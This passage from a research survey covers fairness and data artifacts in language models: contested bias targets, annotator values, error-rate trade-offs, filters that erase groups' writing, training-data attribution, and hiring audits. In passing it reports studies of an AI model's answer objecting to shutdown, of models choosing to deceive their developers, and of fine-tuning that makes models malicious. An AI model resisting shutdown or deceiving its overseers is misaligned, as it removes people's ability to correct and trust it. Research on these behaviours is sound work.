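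The right target may depend on what the model is for. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of loans. A model that forecasts which applications a bank will approve should include the bank's prejudices, since they affect the outcome, but a model that advises the bank on which to approve should not. Both models could be trained on the same past decisions.

*Automating Ambiguity* (2022) objects to the idea of "fixing" bias because that idea assumes a single correct description of reality from which biased data deviates. It also warns that people might still use the supposedly unbiased tool to punish or watch the same groups. The second objection seems stronger, because a developer can aim for a particular target without believing it is the only correct one, but no choice of target can make a harmful use acceptable.

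Sometimes people disagree about the facts as well. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) distinguishes the qualities a decision should depend on, which nobody can observe directly, from the measurements that stand in for them. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements are accurate. The opposite assumption is "we're all equal", which *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) defines as groups not differing in the underlying quality. Under that assumption, a difference in recorded reoffending between two groups must come from how police and courts produce the records.

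*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* assumes a version of "we're all equal" when it reweights toxic comments, and better evidence could in principle show whether that assumption is correct. Evidence could not settle the disagreement about nurses, because everybody can accept the 86.8% figure and still disagree about what a model should learn from it.

### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

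The choice of target also depends on the kind of harm a developer wants to prevent. In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues draw on earlier work to distinguish allocational from representational harms. An allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs. A representational harm occurs when a system depicts a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to acknowledge that it exists.

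A recruiter's model that passes over female surgeons causes an allocational harm, and the fact that most surgeons are men does not justify it. The case is less clear for a model that writes stories. If 87% of its fictional nurses are women, it matches the American workforce, and if all of them are, it exaggerates a real pattern. Some people would object only to the exaggeration, while others would object to both because stories help maintain the expectation that nurses are women.

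Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that researchers often leave such judgments unstated. Of these papers, 32% gave no apparent moral reason for their concern, and many of those focused on system performance. Another 16% gave only vague reasons or none. Thirty papers mentioned allocational harms as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Papers on word representations, for instance, often warned about unfair hiring but then measured stereotypes without testing any hiring system.

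This gap matters more because stereotyped associations may not reliably predict unfair decisions. *Evaluating Social Biases, Fairness, and Applications of Language Models* (Cabello, 2025) treats biased associations and unequal performance between groups as separate phenomena and reports that scores for the two are uncorrelated in practice. A developer who reduces either one therefore can't assume that the other has also decreased.

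Blodgett and colleagues think that representational harms matter even when they don't lead to allocational ones. Their example is a toxicity classifier that scores African American English (AAE) as more offensive. Platforms that use it may remove more of AAE speakers' posts, and speakers may have to change how they write to avoid removal. The scores may also strengthen the view that AAE is bad English, which has long been used to justify treating its speakers worse in schools, housing and courts. Comparing false alarm rates captures the removals but not the stigma. It also assumes that the platform should use a classifier at all, which Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to question.

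### Annotators who disagree about what is toxic

The definition of an artifact leaves the labels in D* to well-trained annotators with the relevant expertise. This avoids the moral choice when annotators make mistakes because they lack information. In the 2019 study of tweets in AAE, for example, workers rated fewer tweets as offensive after learning about the dialect. The moral choice remains when people have the same information but different values.

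Some of the same researchers later studied how annotators' values affect their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in AAE and five contained swearing. The participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a standard set that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

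People who scored higher on this scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (r = −0.57) and less offensive (r = −0.51). Conservatives also rated these posts as less racist than liberals did (r = −0.44). The raters' race made a smaller difference. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black participants gave the posts an average of 3.85 and White participants 3.59.

The results for AAE were much weaker. In the first study, racist beliefs correlated only slightly with rating these posts as racist (r = 0.09) and not significantly with rating them as offensive. Black and White participants did not differ significantly. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, six times each. Conservatives found the AAE posts more offensive and more racist, but many of the posts also contained swear words or slurs. Differences in belief therefore strongly affect who recognises racism,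 but they explain only a little of why people flag AAE.

Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective, a commercial toxicity service. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), and they describe the comparison as a pilot study. The result suggests, but does not establish, that a classifier can inherit one group's view of what is toxic.

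It is reasonable to exclude annotators with racist beliefs as poor judges of racism, but doing so means choosing annotators partly by their values. The choice is harder with beliefs such as support for unrestricted speech or traditional manners, which also predicted some of the ratings. If people who dislike swearing labelled one dataset and people who don't mind it labelled another, each dataset would be free of mistakes by its annotators' standards, but a correlation between swearing and toxicity would be an artifact in only one of them.

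### Equal error rates and unequal precision

Even people who agree on every label can disagree about whether a classifier is fair. Suppose a toxicity classifier catches 80% of toxic posts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones in both group A and group B. Group A writes 500 toxic posts per 1,000, and group B writes 200.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts | 500 | 200 |
| Toxic posts flagged (80%) | 400 | 160 |
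| Harmless posts | 500 | 800 |
| Harmless posts flagged (10%) | 50 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 400/450 = 89% | 160/240 = 67% |

The error rates are equal, so a harmless post has the same chance of being flagged in either group. But the precision, the share of flags that are right, is not. A moderator who deletes every flagged post will be wrong about one in nine of group A's deletions and one in three of group B's. In general, if p is the share of posts that are toxic, c the share of toxic posts caught and f the share of harmless posts flagged,

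precision = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

With c and f fixed, precision rises with p, so two groups with different values of p cannot have the same precision unless c or f is 0. To raise group B's precision to 89% while still catching 160 toxic posts, the classifier could wrongly flag only 20 of the 800 harmless ones, or 2.5%. Harmless posts from group A would then be four times as likely to be flagged as harmless posts from group B.

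Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version for systems that give each person a probability. Their first condition is that the probabilities are accurate within each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have the property being predicted. The second is that people who have the property get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who lack it do too. All three conditions can hold only if the system predicts perfectly or the property is equally common in both groups. They can hold approximately only if one of those two cases is close to true. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed a similar conflict in tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend.

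Both papers followed a dispute about COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry, the news site ProPublica found in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely than White ones to have been rated high risk. Defenders of the tool answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups, and both sides' figures were correct.

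Philosophers still disagree about which measure matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hedden holds that fairness requires a score to be equally good evidence for every group. Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve that accuracy without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. When a model is used to delete posts, the false alarm rate seems to matter more, because people who write something harmless have a complaint if belonging to their group makes deletion more likely. When it is used to decide which posts a human moderator should check first, precision may matter more.

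The calculation also assumes that the toxicity labels are correct. Suppose annotators misread the dialect and wrongly labelled 300 of group A's 500 "toxic" posts, and the classifier flags 80% of these, the same rate as for the correctly labelled toxic posts. Group A then actually has 200 toxic posts and 800 harmless ones, the same as group B. The classifier flags 240 of the mislabelled posts and 50 of the other harmless ones, so its false alarm rate is 290/800, or 36%, for group A and 10% for group B. An audit that used the original labels would find a rate of 10% for both groups. The choice of D* therefore affects the measurement of fairness as well as the training data.

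*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) argues for moving from formal to substantive fairness, which means considering what the formulas leave out, including the range of possible decisions. Mitchell and colleagues point out that courts could help defendants get to their hearings or send them reminders, instead of only choosing between detention and release. Similarly, before a platform deletes a post, it could ask the user to reconsider it. The formulas would still conflict mathematically, but a false alarm would do less harm.

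### Filters that remove the people they are meant to protect

Developers also decide what D* should look like when they clean web text before pretraining, usually to remove hateful, obscene or low-quality pages. But the *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024), a guide to research on language models, describes what counts as dirty data as "highly subjective". A filter can also remove some groups' writing much more often than others'.

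*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examines C4, a widely used collection of web text whose creators dropped every page containing a word from a blocklist. The list includes "sex" and the reclaimed form of the n-word. This filter removed 42% of the documents in AAE and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Only 0.07% of the remaining documents were in AAE. These figures rely on the tweet-based dialect model that the 2019 study also used. The model may be less accurate on web pages, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

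Many of the pages the list excluded were about science, medicine, law or politics, and only about 31% were mainly sexual. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were especially likely to be excluded. In a small sample checked by hand, 22% of the excluded pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, including some that discussed same-sex marriage.

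Filters that score pages without a word list can be unfair too. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) cites earlier work showing that the quality filter for GPT-3's training data was more likely to approve text from larger, urban schools in wealthier areas. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), some filters unexpectedly had their largest effect on mentions of men, and the removal of harmful text could not explain this.

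Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited both pretraining filters and guardrails, which are models that check text while a language model is in use. They took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, picked out sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin, and ran four filters and three guardrails on them. The filters were the Shutterstock list of sexual terms, which C4's creators used as their blocklist; Hatebase, a list of slurs; and two trained classifiers, Dolma and HateBERT.

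| System | Type | Flagged, cisgender mentions | Flagged, transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | Filter | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase | Filter | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma | Filter | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | Filter | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guardrail | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | Guardrail | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | Guardrail | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The Shutterstock list and all three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people. They also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Stranisci and colleagues call the result "epistemic erasure", because a model may see less text about these groups in training and also have its own text about them blocked. Meta, Alibaba and an academic group built the three guardrails separately, so the pattern is unlikely to be one developer's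 mistake. However, the other three filters flagged transgender mentions about as often as cisgender mentions, or less often.

The percentages also need care because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. Suppose the filters together flagged 10% of all sentences that mention transgender people and 20% of those that mention cisgender people. The Shutterstock list would then have flagged 7.7% of the first group and 9.7% of the second, the opposite of what the table seems to show. The comparison is more informative for the guardrails, which were not used to select the sentences, but it still applies only to text that a filter had flagged.

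Unequal flag rates also do not show that the flags are wrong. If words for transgender people appear more often in pornography on the web, a filter for sexual content will remove more of the sentences that contain them, even if it classifies every sentence correctly. This would be another accurate correlation with an unfair effect, because a model trained on the remaining text would learn less about transgender people.

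To find out whether the removals were justified, Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students judge 500 sentences, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. This suggests that the systems remove far more than these students would, but it is not an estimate of the error rate across the web, because there were only two students and the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students gave the same answer 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

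Their reasons show how hard it is to specify a clean dataset. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as commodities, including an advertisement for webcam performers. They marked 22 to keep because removing them would make sex workers less visible, including an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad. Both concerns are about fairness to sex workers, but they led to opposite decisions about very similar text.

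Developers still have reason to filter. Stranisci and colleagues cite evidence that removing toxic text makes models less likely to produce unsafe text, though it also makes them perform somewhat worse on tests. But a developer who filters for fairness has to check whose text the filter removes. The *Ethics Whitepaper* mentions a proposal to rebalance or rewrite data instead, which might avoid some of the losses, but someone would still have to decide what the balance should be.

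### Using a target that people can dispute

People who favour repairing data can accept nearly all of this and still defend their work. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes fairness as an "essentially contested" concept, whose meaning people may keep disputing even when they share some general understanding of it. But institutions apply disputed standards all the time. For example, Mitchell and colleagues note that American credit reports omit bankruptcies after seven or ten years. The information is accurate and may well help predict who will repay a loan, but lawmakers excluded it because they thought people should not have to answer for it forever. A developer can treat the link between gender and nursing the same way by stating that a hiring model should not use it and then measuring how much the model still does.

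An explicit standard also makes labelling more consistent. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish between datasets that record what different people believe and datasets that apply one stated belief. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups and asked every group whether each of the same 200 tweets was hateful. The tweets came from the collection in which the dialect problem was first found. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20 in the group that gave personal opinions, 0.15 in the group that had only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group that had detailed written guidelines. The improvement therefore came from the detail and not just from being told to follow a standard.

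Annotators can agree closely and still produce unfair labels, for example if the guidelines require them to mark a reclaimed slur as hateful. Röttger and colleagues say the advantage of guidelines is that people can read them, challenge them and ask for changes, which they can't do when the standard exists only in the minds of anonymous workers. Blodgett and colleagues similarly urge researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why, but they also want the affected communities to have more power over the decision.

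The same approach can work for unlabelled web text. *SoUnD Framework*, by Díaz, Dev and colleagues, sets out a way to record who appears in a dataset, what the content is and how the two are associated, so that a team can use this record to decide whether to filter or rebalance. Such a record would have shown C4's creators how little AAE their blocklist left in the dataset.

This reply is convincing for a model with one purpose. Once a developer has chosen a target, a true correlation that the target excludes is a departure from D* like any other, and the methods for finding and correcting artifacts apply to it. The developer still has to persuade others that the target is good, and a model may still apply a written policy badly. Chance and Chang's tests of moderation systems showed how far such systems can be from the judgment of the communities concerned.

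The reply is weaker for general-purpose language models, because different uses need different targets. A model should say that about 87% of American nurses are women when asked for the figure, but ignore it when asked to compare two applicants for a nursing job. Balancing the pretraining data would make the model's answer about the figure worse, while leaving the data unchanged would not stop the model from using the correlation to compare applicants. No single choice of D* for the pretraining data can ensure that the model both learns the correlation and ignores it when it should.

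## Whether artifacts can be traced in models trained on web-scale text

Developers of a chat model may want to know which training text caused an unfair habit. Researchers can now estimate this for models with tens of billions of parameters, and on small fine-tuning datasets the estimates are good enough to guide repairs. The evidence that they can guide repairs is much weaker for web-scale text. Different methods identify different documents as the source, and in one experiment, deleting the tenth of the documents most responsible for toxic output reduced the toxicity by no more than 10%.

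### Behaviour without labels

The search for artifacts in a fine-tuning dataset starts from its labels, but web text has no separate labels. In pretraining, a model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so every word acts as the label for the preceding text. The link between "nurse" and a following "she" is one of countless such correlations, and counting words against labels, which exposed "nobody" in SNLI, would return far too many candidates. Auditors therefore start with something the model wrote and look for the training documents that made it more likely.

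An auditor tracing an artifact has to search several stages of training. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a chat model on example conversations and then train it further on ratings of its answers. Steed and colleagues showed with toxicity classifiers that either pretraining or fine-tuning can be enough to sustain a disparity, so an auditor who searches only one stage may miss the source. Outsiders can rarely search any stage. The developers of Llama and DeepSeek, for example, publish their models' parameters but not the training text.

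### Inverting a matrix with one row per parameter

The formula for influence functions requires the inverse of the Hessian H, which has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would have 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. Earlier researchers used an iterative method that avoids constructing H, but it can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and it has to start again for every new output. The largest models they had handled had 300 million parameters.

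Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, reached 52 billion by replacing H with an approximation that is easy to invert. They ignore interactions between layers, so each layer gets its own, smaller matrix. Within a layer, the gradient for the weight that connects input j to output k is a_j × s_k, where a_j is the signal arriving at the input and s_k measures how the loss responds to the output. Each entry of the layer's matrix is an average of the product of two such gradients, which they approximate as

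average(a_j s_k × a_m s_n) ≈ average(a_j a_m) × average(s_k s_n).

This step assumes that the incoming signals are unrelated to the responses at the outputs. If so, the full matrix is the Kronecker product A ⊗ S of two small matrices, A for pairs of inputs and S for pairs of outputs. In this product, every entry of A multiplies a complete copy of S. The inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so it is enough to invert A and S.

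A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full matrix would have 10¹² entries, while the two tables have a million each. The number of operations needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width, so using the tables reduces it from about 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10⁹. The independence assumption is only roughly true, so Grosse and colleagues use the actual gradients to re-estimate the curvature along each direction that A and S pick out. They also add a small constant to every value so that directions with almost no curvature do not dominate the result.

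The method also needs a gradient for every training document it considers, so applying it to a whole pretraining corpus would take about as much computation as pretraining. One solution was to examine only the 10,000 text sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the output, but that misses any document related in meaning but not in wording. The other was to process many outputs in one pass over a random sample. Grosse and colleagues used this second approach to scan at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens, which is a small fraction of a corpus of trillions.

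Retraining a large model to check the estimates was impractical, so Grosse and colleagues compared them with a more limited quantity, the change in the model if a sequence received extra weight while a penalty kept the model close to its current state. The new method matched this quantity about as well as the iterative one and was far faster. They acknowledge that they did not test how well the quantity reflects what happens over a full training run, where a model's internal organisation can change in ways that no small adjustment would predict.

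### Influence spread over many documents

An influence of 1 means that adding another copy of a sequence to the training data would multiply the probability of the model's answer by e, or about 2.7. In the 52-billion-parameter model, values above 0.1, which would raise the probability by about 11%, were rare. Grosse and colleagues plotted influence scores for eight answers, and no sequence scored above 1 for any of them. But in a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. If an unfair habit had a similar pattern, a developer couldn't remove it by deleting a single document but could still concentrate on a small share of the data.

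Word searches become less useful as models grow. Grosse and colleagues traced an answer in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For their smallest model, with 810 million parameters, the most influential training sequences shared phrases with the answer, such as one about a coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a science fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where most of the team worked, adds that the same English sequences influenced Korean and Turkish translations of the answer, more strongly in larger models. A stereotype in English text might therefore affect what a model writes in other languages.

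Word order mattered more than expected. A training sequence had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. Text that mentions "she" before "nurse" might therefore do little to make a model continue "The nurse said that" with "she". If so, counting the documents that contain both words would overstate their effect.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, worked with models small enough to retrain. Their method slightly adjusts a model to make a sentence it generated more likely, adjusts a copy to make the sentence less likely, and picks the training passages on which the two differ most. For four sentences from a model trained on books, they removed the top 20 to 100 passages and retrained from scratch. The retrained models assigned the sentences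 lower probability than models retrained without the passages picked by rival methods.

Berdoz and colleagues also measured how much one more training step on the top passages changed a sentence's probability. For a model trained on Wikipedia, the change was 134% with one passage and 77% with twenty. For the model trained on books, where the aim was to trace style, the change rose from 98% with one passage to 471% with twenty. Facts can often be traced to one passage, while style comes from many. Dialect is more like style than fact, so prejudice against a dialect may also be hard to trace to a few documents, though they did not study it.

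Grosse and colleagues studied only pretrained models. Their results concern how a model became able to give a response, not why fine-tuning later made that response more likely than others.

### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

A model's answer usually contains more than the behaviour an auditor is worried about. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe a fine-tuned model that answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food.

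Their alternative starts from a direction v in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The direction represents a concept such as "evil", and the stronger the concept, the larger the product v · a, where a is the list of activations. In the influence formula, they replace the gradient of the loss on an answer with the gradient of v · a. The result estimates how much each training example strengthened the concept. A much cheaper version, the vector filter, skips the gradients and the Hessian and scores each training example directly:

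score(i) = v · a(i)

Kowal and colleagues tested these methods on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and four fine-tuning datasets. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless, and half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, mistaken mathematics or extreme opinions. Training on the harmful examples can make a model malicious on unrelated topics. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones, fine-tuned again, and had another language model rate the result for "evil" from 0 to 100. Removing the top examples lowered the rating in every case, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on every dataset. Training on only the worst 10–20% of examples could produce a more malicious model than training on all of them.

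The vector filter scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. At those speeds, 10 million examples would take about a week with the filter and more than four months with Concept Influence. But the filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, where the bad examples look nothing like the malicious answers they lead to.

The next experiment used OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations of which 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning on all of the English conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter judged safest also gave a score of 67, but an "evil" rating of 0.8. Some of this benefit may come from using less data, since the "evil" rating rose with the amount of data.

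These experiments are good evidence that attribution can find harmful fine-tuning examples when someone knows what to look for. They are weaker evidence that it can find the sources of unfair bias, because half of each artificial dataset was bad, a far higher share than an auditor would expect in web text, and "evil" is a much cruder trait than a tendency to misjudge one group. The user must also name the concept in advance, so the method, like older ones, does not reveal artifacts nobody suspects.

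Filtering by concept could also repeat the mistakes of blocklists. In the revenge example, the feature most strongly tied to "evil" was one for text about slavery and race relations. Nearly all of its influence came from the bad half of that dataset, but on the open web the same feature would presumably respond to history books and civil rights journalism.

### How far the methods agree

Two auditors who traced the same biased answer with different methods would probably blame different documents. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families, which rely on gradients, the model's internal states, similarity as judged by a separate model, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on five datasets and had every method score 1,000 random training documents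 for each.

One of their tests checks how often one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family of methods. Between families, it passed 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used a separate model's judgment of similarity. Even within a family, accuracy could be as low as 56%, as it was for two gradient methods on a general instruction dataset, the one most like the data behind a chat model. The full rankings from gradient methods and from methods based on a separate model's judgment had almost no correlation.

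Kowal and colleagues had found the same split on a smaller scale. Scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of their four datasets, and less on the fourth, although both methods use gradients and the same approximation of H. Methods that used the concept direction agreed more with one another. Both papers' results therefore support the view that the families measure different things, although Schoenegger and Roth did not include Concept Influence.

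It is harder to explain why methods that disagree so much can be about equally useful for cleaning data, as the vector filter was on OpenAssistant. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that a task may only require methods to agree on which of two examples matters more, not on the whole ranking. A developer who wants a safer dataset can accept the disagreement, but it is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to establish why a model treated someone unfairly, because Schoenegger and Roth did not test which methods are right. They also warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim.

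### Deleting what has been traced

Deleting training examples works well when the fault is narrow. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in training data, for instance by changing "Italy" to "Canada" in a sentence about where a cheese comes from. They tested each attribution method by removing the ten examples it ranked as most responsible for each altered name, then retraining the model. The model then repeated the false facts less often than it did when they removed examples chosen by simpler methods.

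Toxicity was harder to remove. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) used the approximation from Grosse and colleagues to trace toxic output in a model with 160 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens of web text. According to the summary in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores cut toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half cut it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse at predicting text.

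The document scores had conflated toxic passages with common function words and odd words in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the influence on non-toxic answers and looking for dense clusters of high-scoring words. They kept every document but penalised the model during pretraining for learning the selected words, about 2% of the total. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level in models with up to a billion parameters, with little loss of fluency.

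The traces were useful only after the researchers had worked out why the first attempt failed. Matlin and colleagues point out that nobody has checked whether the approach works on a different collection of text, or whether it beats a low-compute classifier that flags toxic words once the compute needed for tracing is included. They also stress that evidence of what shaped one model doesn't show that changing the data will improve the next.

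Toxicity also differs from unfairness. A method that suppresses toxic words could reduce abuse of a group but, like the blocklists, suppress that group's own way of writing. Comparing overall toxicity before and after would not reveal this.

### Whether filters make models more capable

Developers also filter web text to make models more capable. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether this works. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five standard filters, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They then trained models of different sizes on each version for as long as it helped, repeating the text many times if necessary, and measured how well the models predicted three collections of cleaner text.

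For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample was worse than most of the filtered ones and showed no sign of catching up. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually beat all five filtered ones. Adding documents with their words in random order, in one case twice the size of the original sample, even improved a 330-million-parameter model if training went on long enough. When the added text was eight times the size of the sample, the model had not yet caught up when training stopped. Mohri and colleagues attribute this to capacity, arguing that a large model can handle bad text separately from good text, while in a small one the two interfere.

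The result applies only to developers with enormous computing power. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate from samples of up to 10 billion tokens and project that training on the full 240 trillion tokens would beat training on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations. This is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs.

Large models may still be vulnerable to artifacts. A model can learn to recognise scrambled documents because they are strange inputs, whereas an artifact is a misleading relation between an ordinary input and the answer. Mohri and colleagues expect data containing such relations to do harm, and give the example of a model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen. They found few such errors about academic subjects in Common Crawl. In astronomy, for instance, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported the right answer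 and 0.14 contradicted it. There is no reason to expect the ratio to be as favourable for stereotypes.

They did not measure fairness, and their measure of capability could easily miss a loss of fairness. One of the three test collections was C4, whose blocklist left very little text in African American English, so a model could get much better or worse at that dialect with hardly any effect on the score. Still, the finding weakens one argument for filters that remove some groups' writing, since the discarded text may be worth having in a large enough model.

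### Adding text, and the missing test of social bias

The clearest evidence that pretraining text shapes a chat model's conduct concerns how models behave as AI systems. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 500 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. They then asked each model, in thousands of imagined situations, to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text was artificial documents showing AI systems behaving badly or well. The researchers wrote these documents to match only the first of two sets of questions.

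| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, matched questions | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing text about AI. The benefit extended to questions the documents had not covered and persisted through later training. After identical fine-tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful and harmless, the model with good examples made the harmful choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Its scores on tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer could try this without pretraining a new model from scratch.

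One result suggests that bad text does not always make a worse model. After fine-tuning, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on unfiltered data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make a behaviour easier to target later.

The same approach might work for social bias, for example by adding text in which men are nurses and women are surgeons. But a model's associations with millions of ordinary words may be harder to change than its representation of how an AI assistant behaves. Balancing pronouns also barely helped the occupation classifiers that Steed and colleagues studied.

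*Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to choose which text to change. Its system finds mentions of demographic groups in Common Crawl and classifies the attitude the text expresses towards each one. A direct test of fairness would pretrain matched models on the original and changed versions of a corpus, fine-tune them in the same way, and compare how often each one treats members of different groups unfairly. The experiments on toxicity, capability and AI conduct are not a substitute for this test. At the scale Tice and colleagues used, each model took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics chip, which a large developer can afford but most outside critics cannot.

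### When the data is closed

Someone without access to a model can sometimes use a substitute to trace the influence of its training data. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, trained a substitute on the same data as the target model and traced influence through it. This worked well when the two models had the same general architecture, even if they differed in size, but failed when their architectures differed. Even an untrained network gave somewhat useful scores.

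An outsider can do all of this only with the training data, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a requirement because without candidate documents there is nothing to score. They hope transparency laws will help, and cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. A summary could show that a corpus contains little African American English, but computing a document's influence requires the document itself.

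Even full access to the training data would not settle whether artifacts can be traced, because a model can pick up traits from another model's generated data that shows no visible sign of them, an effect called subliminal learning. Outsiders can still compare how a finished model treats different groups of people, which requires only permission to use it.

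## What unfair bias remains in language models in use

Recent tests of finished language models found that newer ones no longer favour White-sounding names when they screen résumés, but that models still judge people differently by dialect or accent. In one experiment, models also developed preferences among groups that the researchers had made up, which no training text could have described.

### Names on résumés

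Economists measure hiring discrimination by sending employers pairs of equivalent résumés, one with a name more common among Black Americans and one with a name more common among White Americans. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this method on fourteen language models, with 24,024 paired tests for each. Every model released in 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points. The human benchmark, a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters at 108 large American companies, found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of White names.

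On this task, recent models are therefore less likely than those employers to disadvantage Black applicants, although some now treat White applicants worse. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between model generations. This seems more likely to result from a change in how developers fine-tune their models than from a change in web text, but an audit of finished models can't show which.

Many employers leave the final hiring decision to a person, which may not help much if the model is biased. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people showed little bias when they chose candidates without AI recommendations. When they used a severely biased system, they followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. Bias was 13% lower among participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations.

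### The same people rejected by many employers

An unfair employer does less harm if applicants can go elsewhere. But if many employers buy screening software from one company, the next employer's software may reject the same people. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all of which used software from pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. The software did not use language models. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, and a classifier then recommended them for the position or did not.

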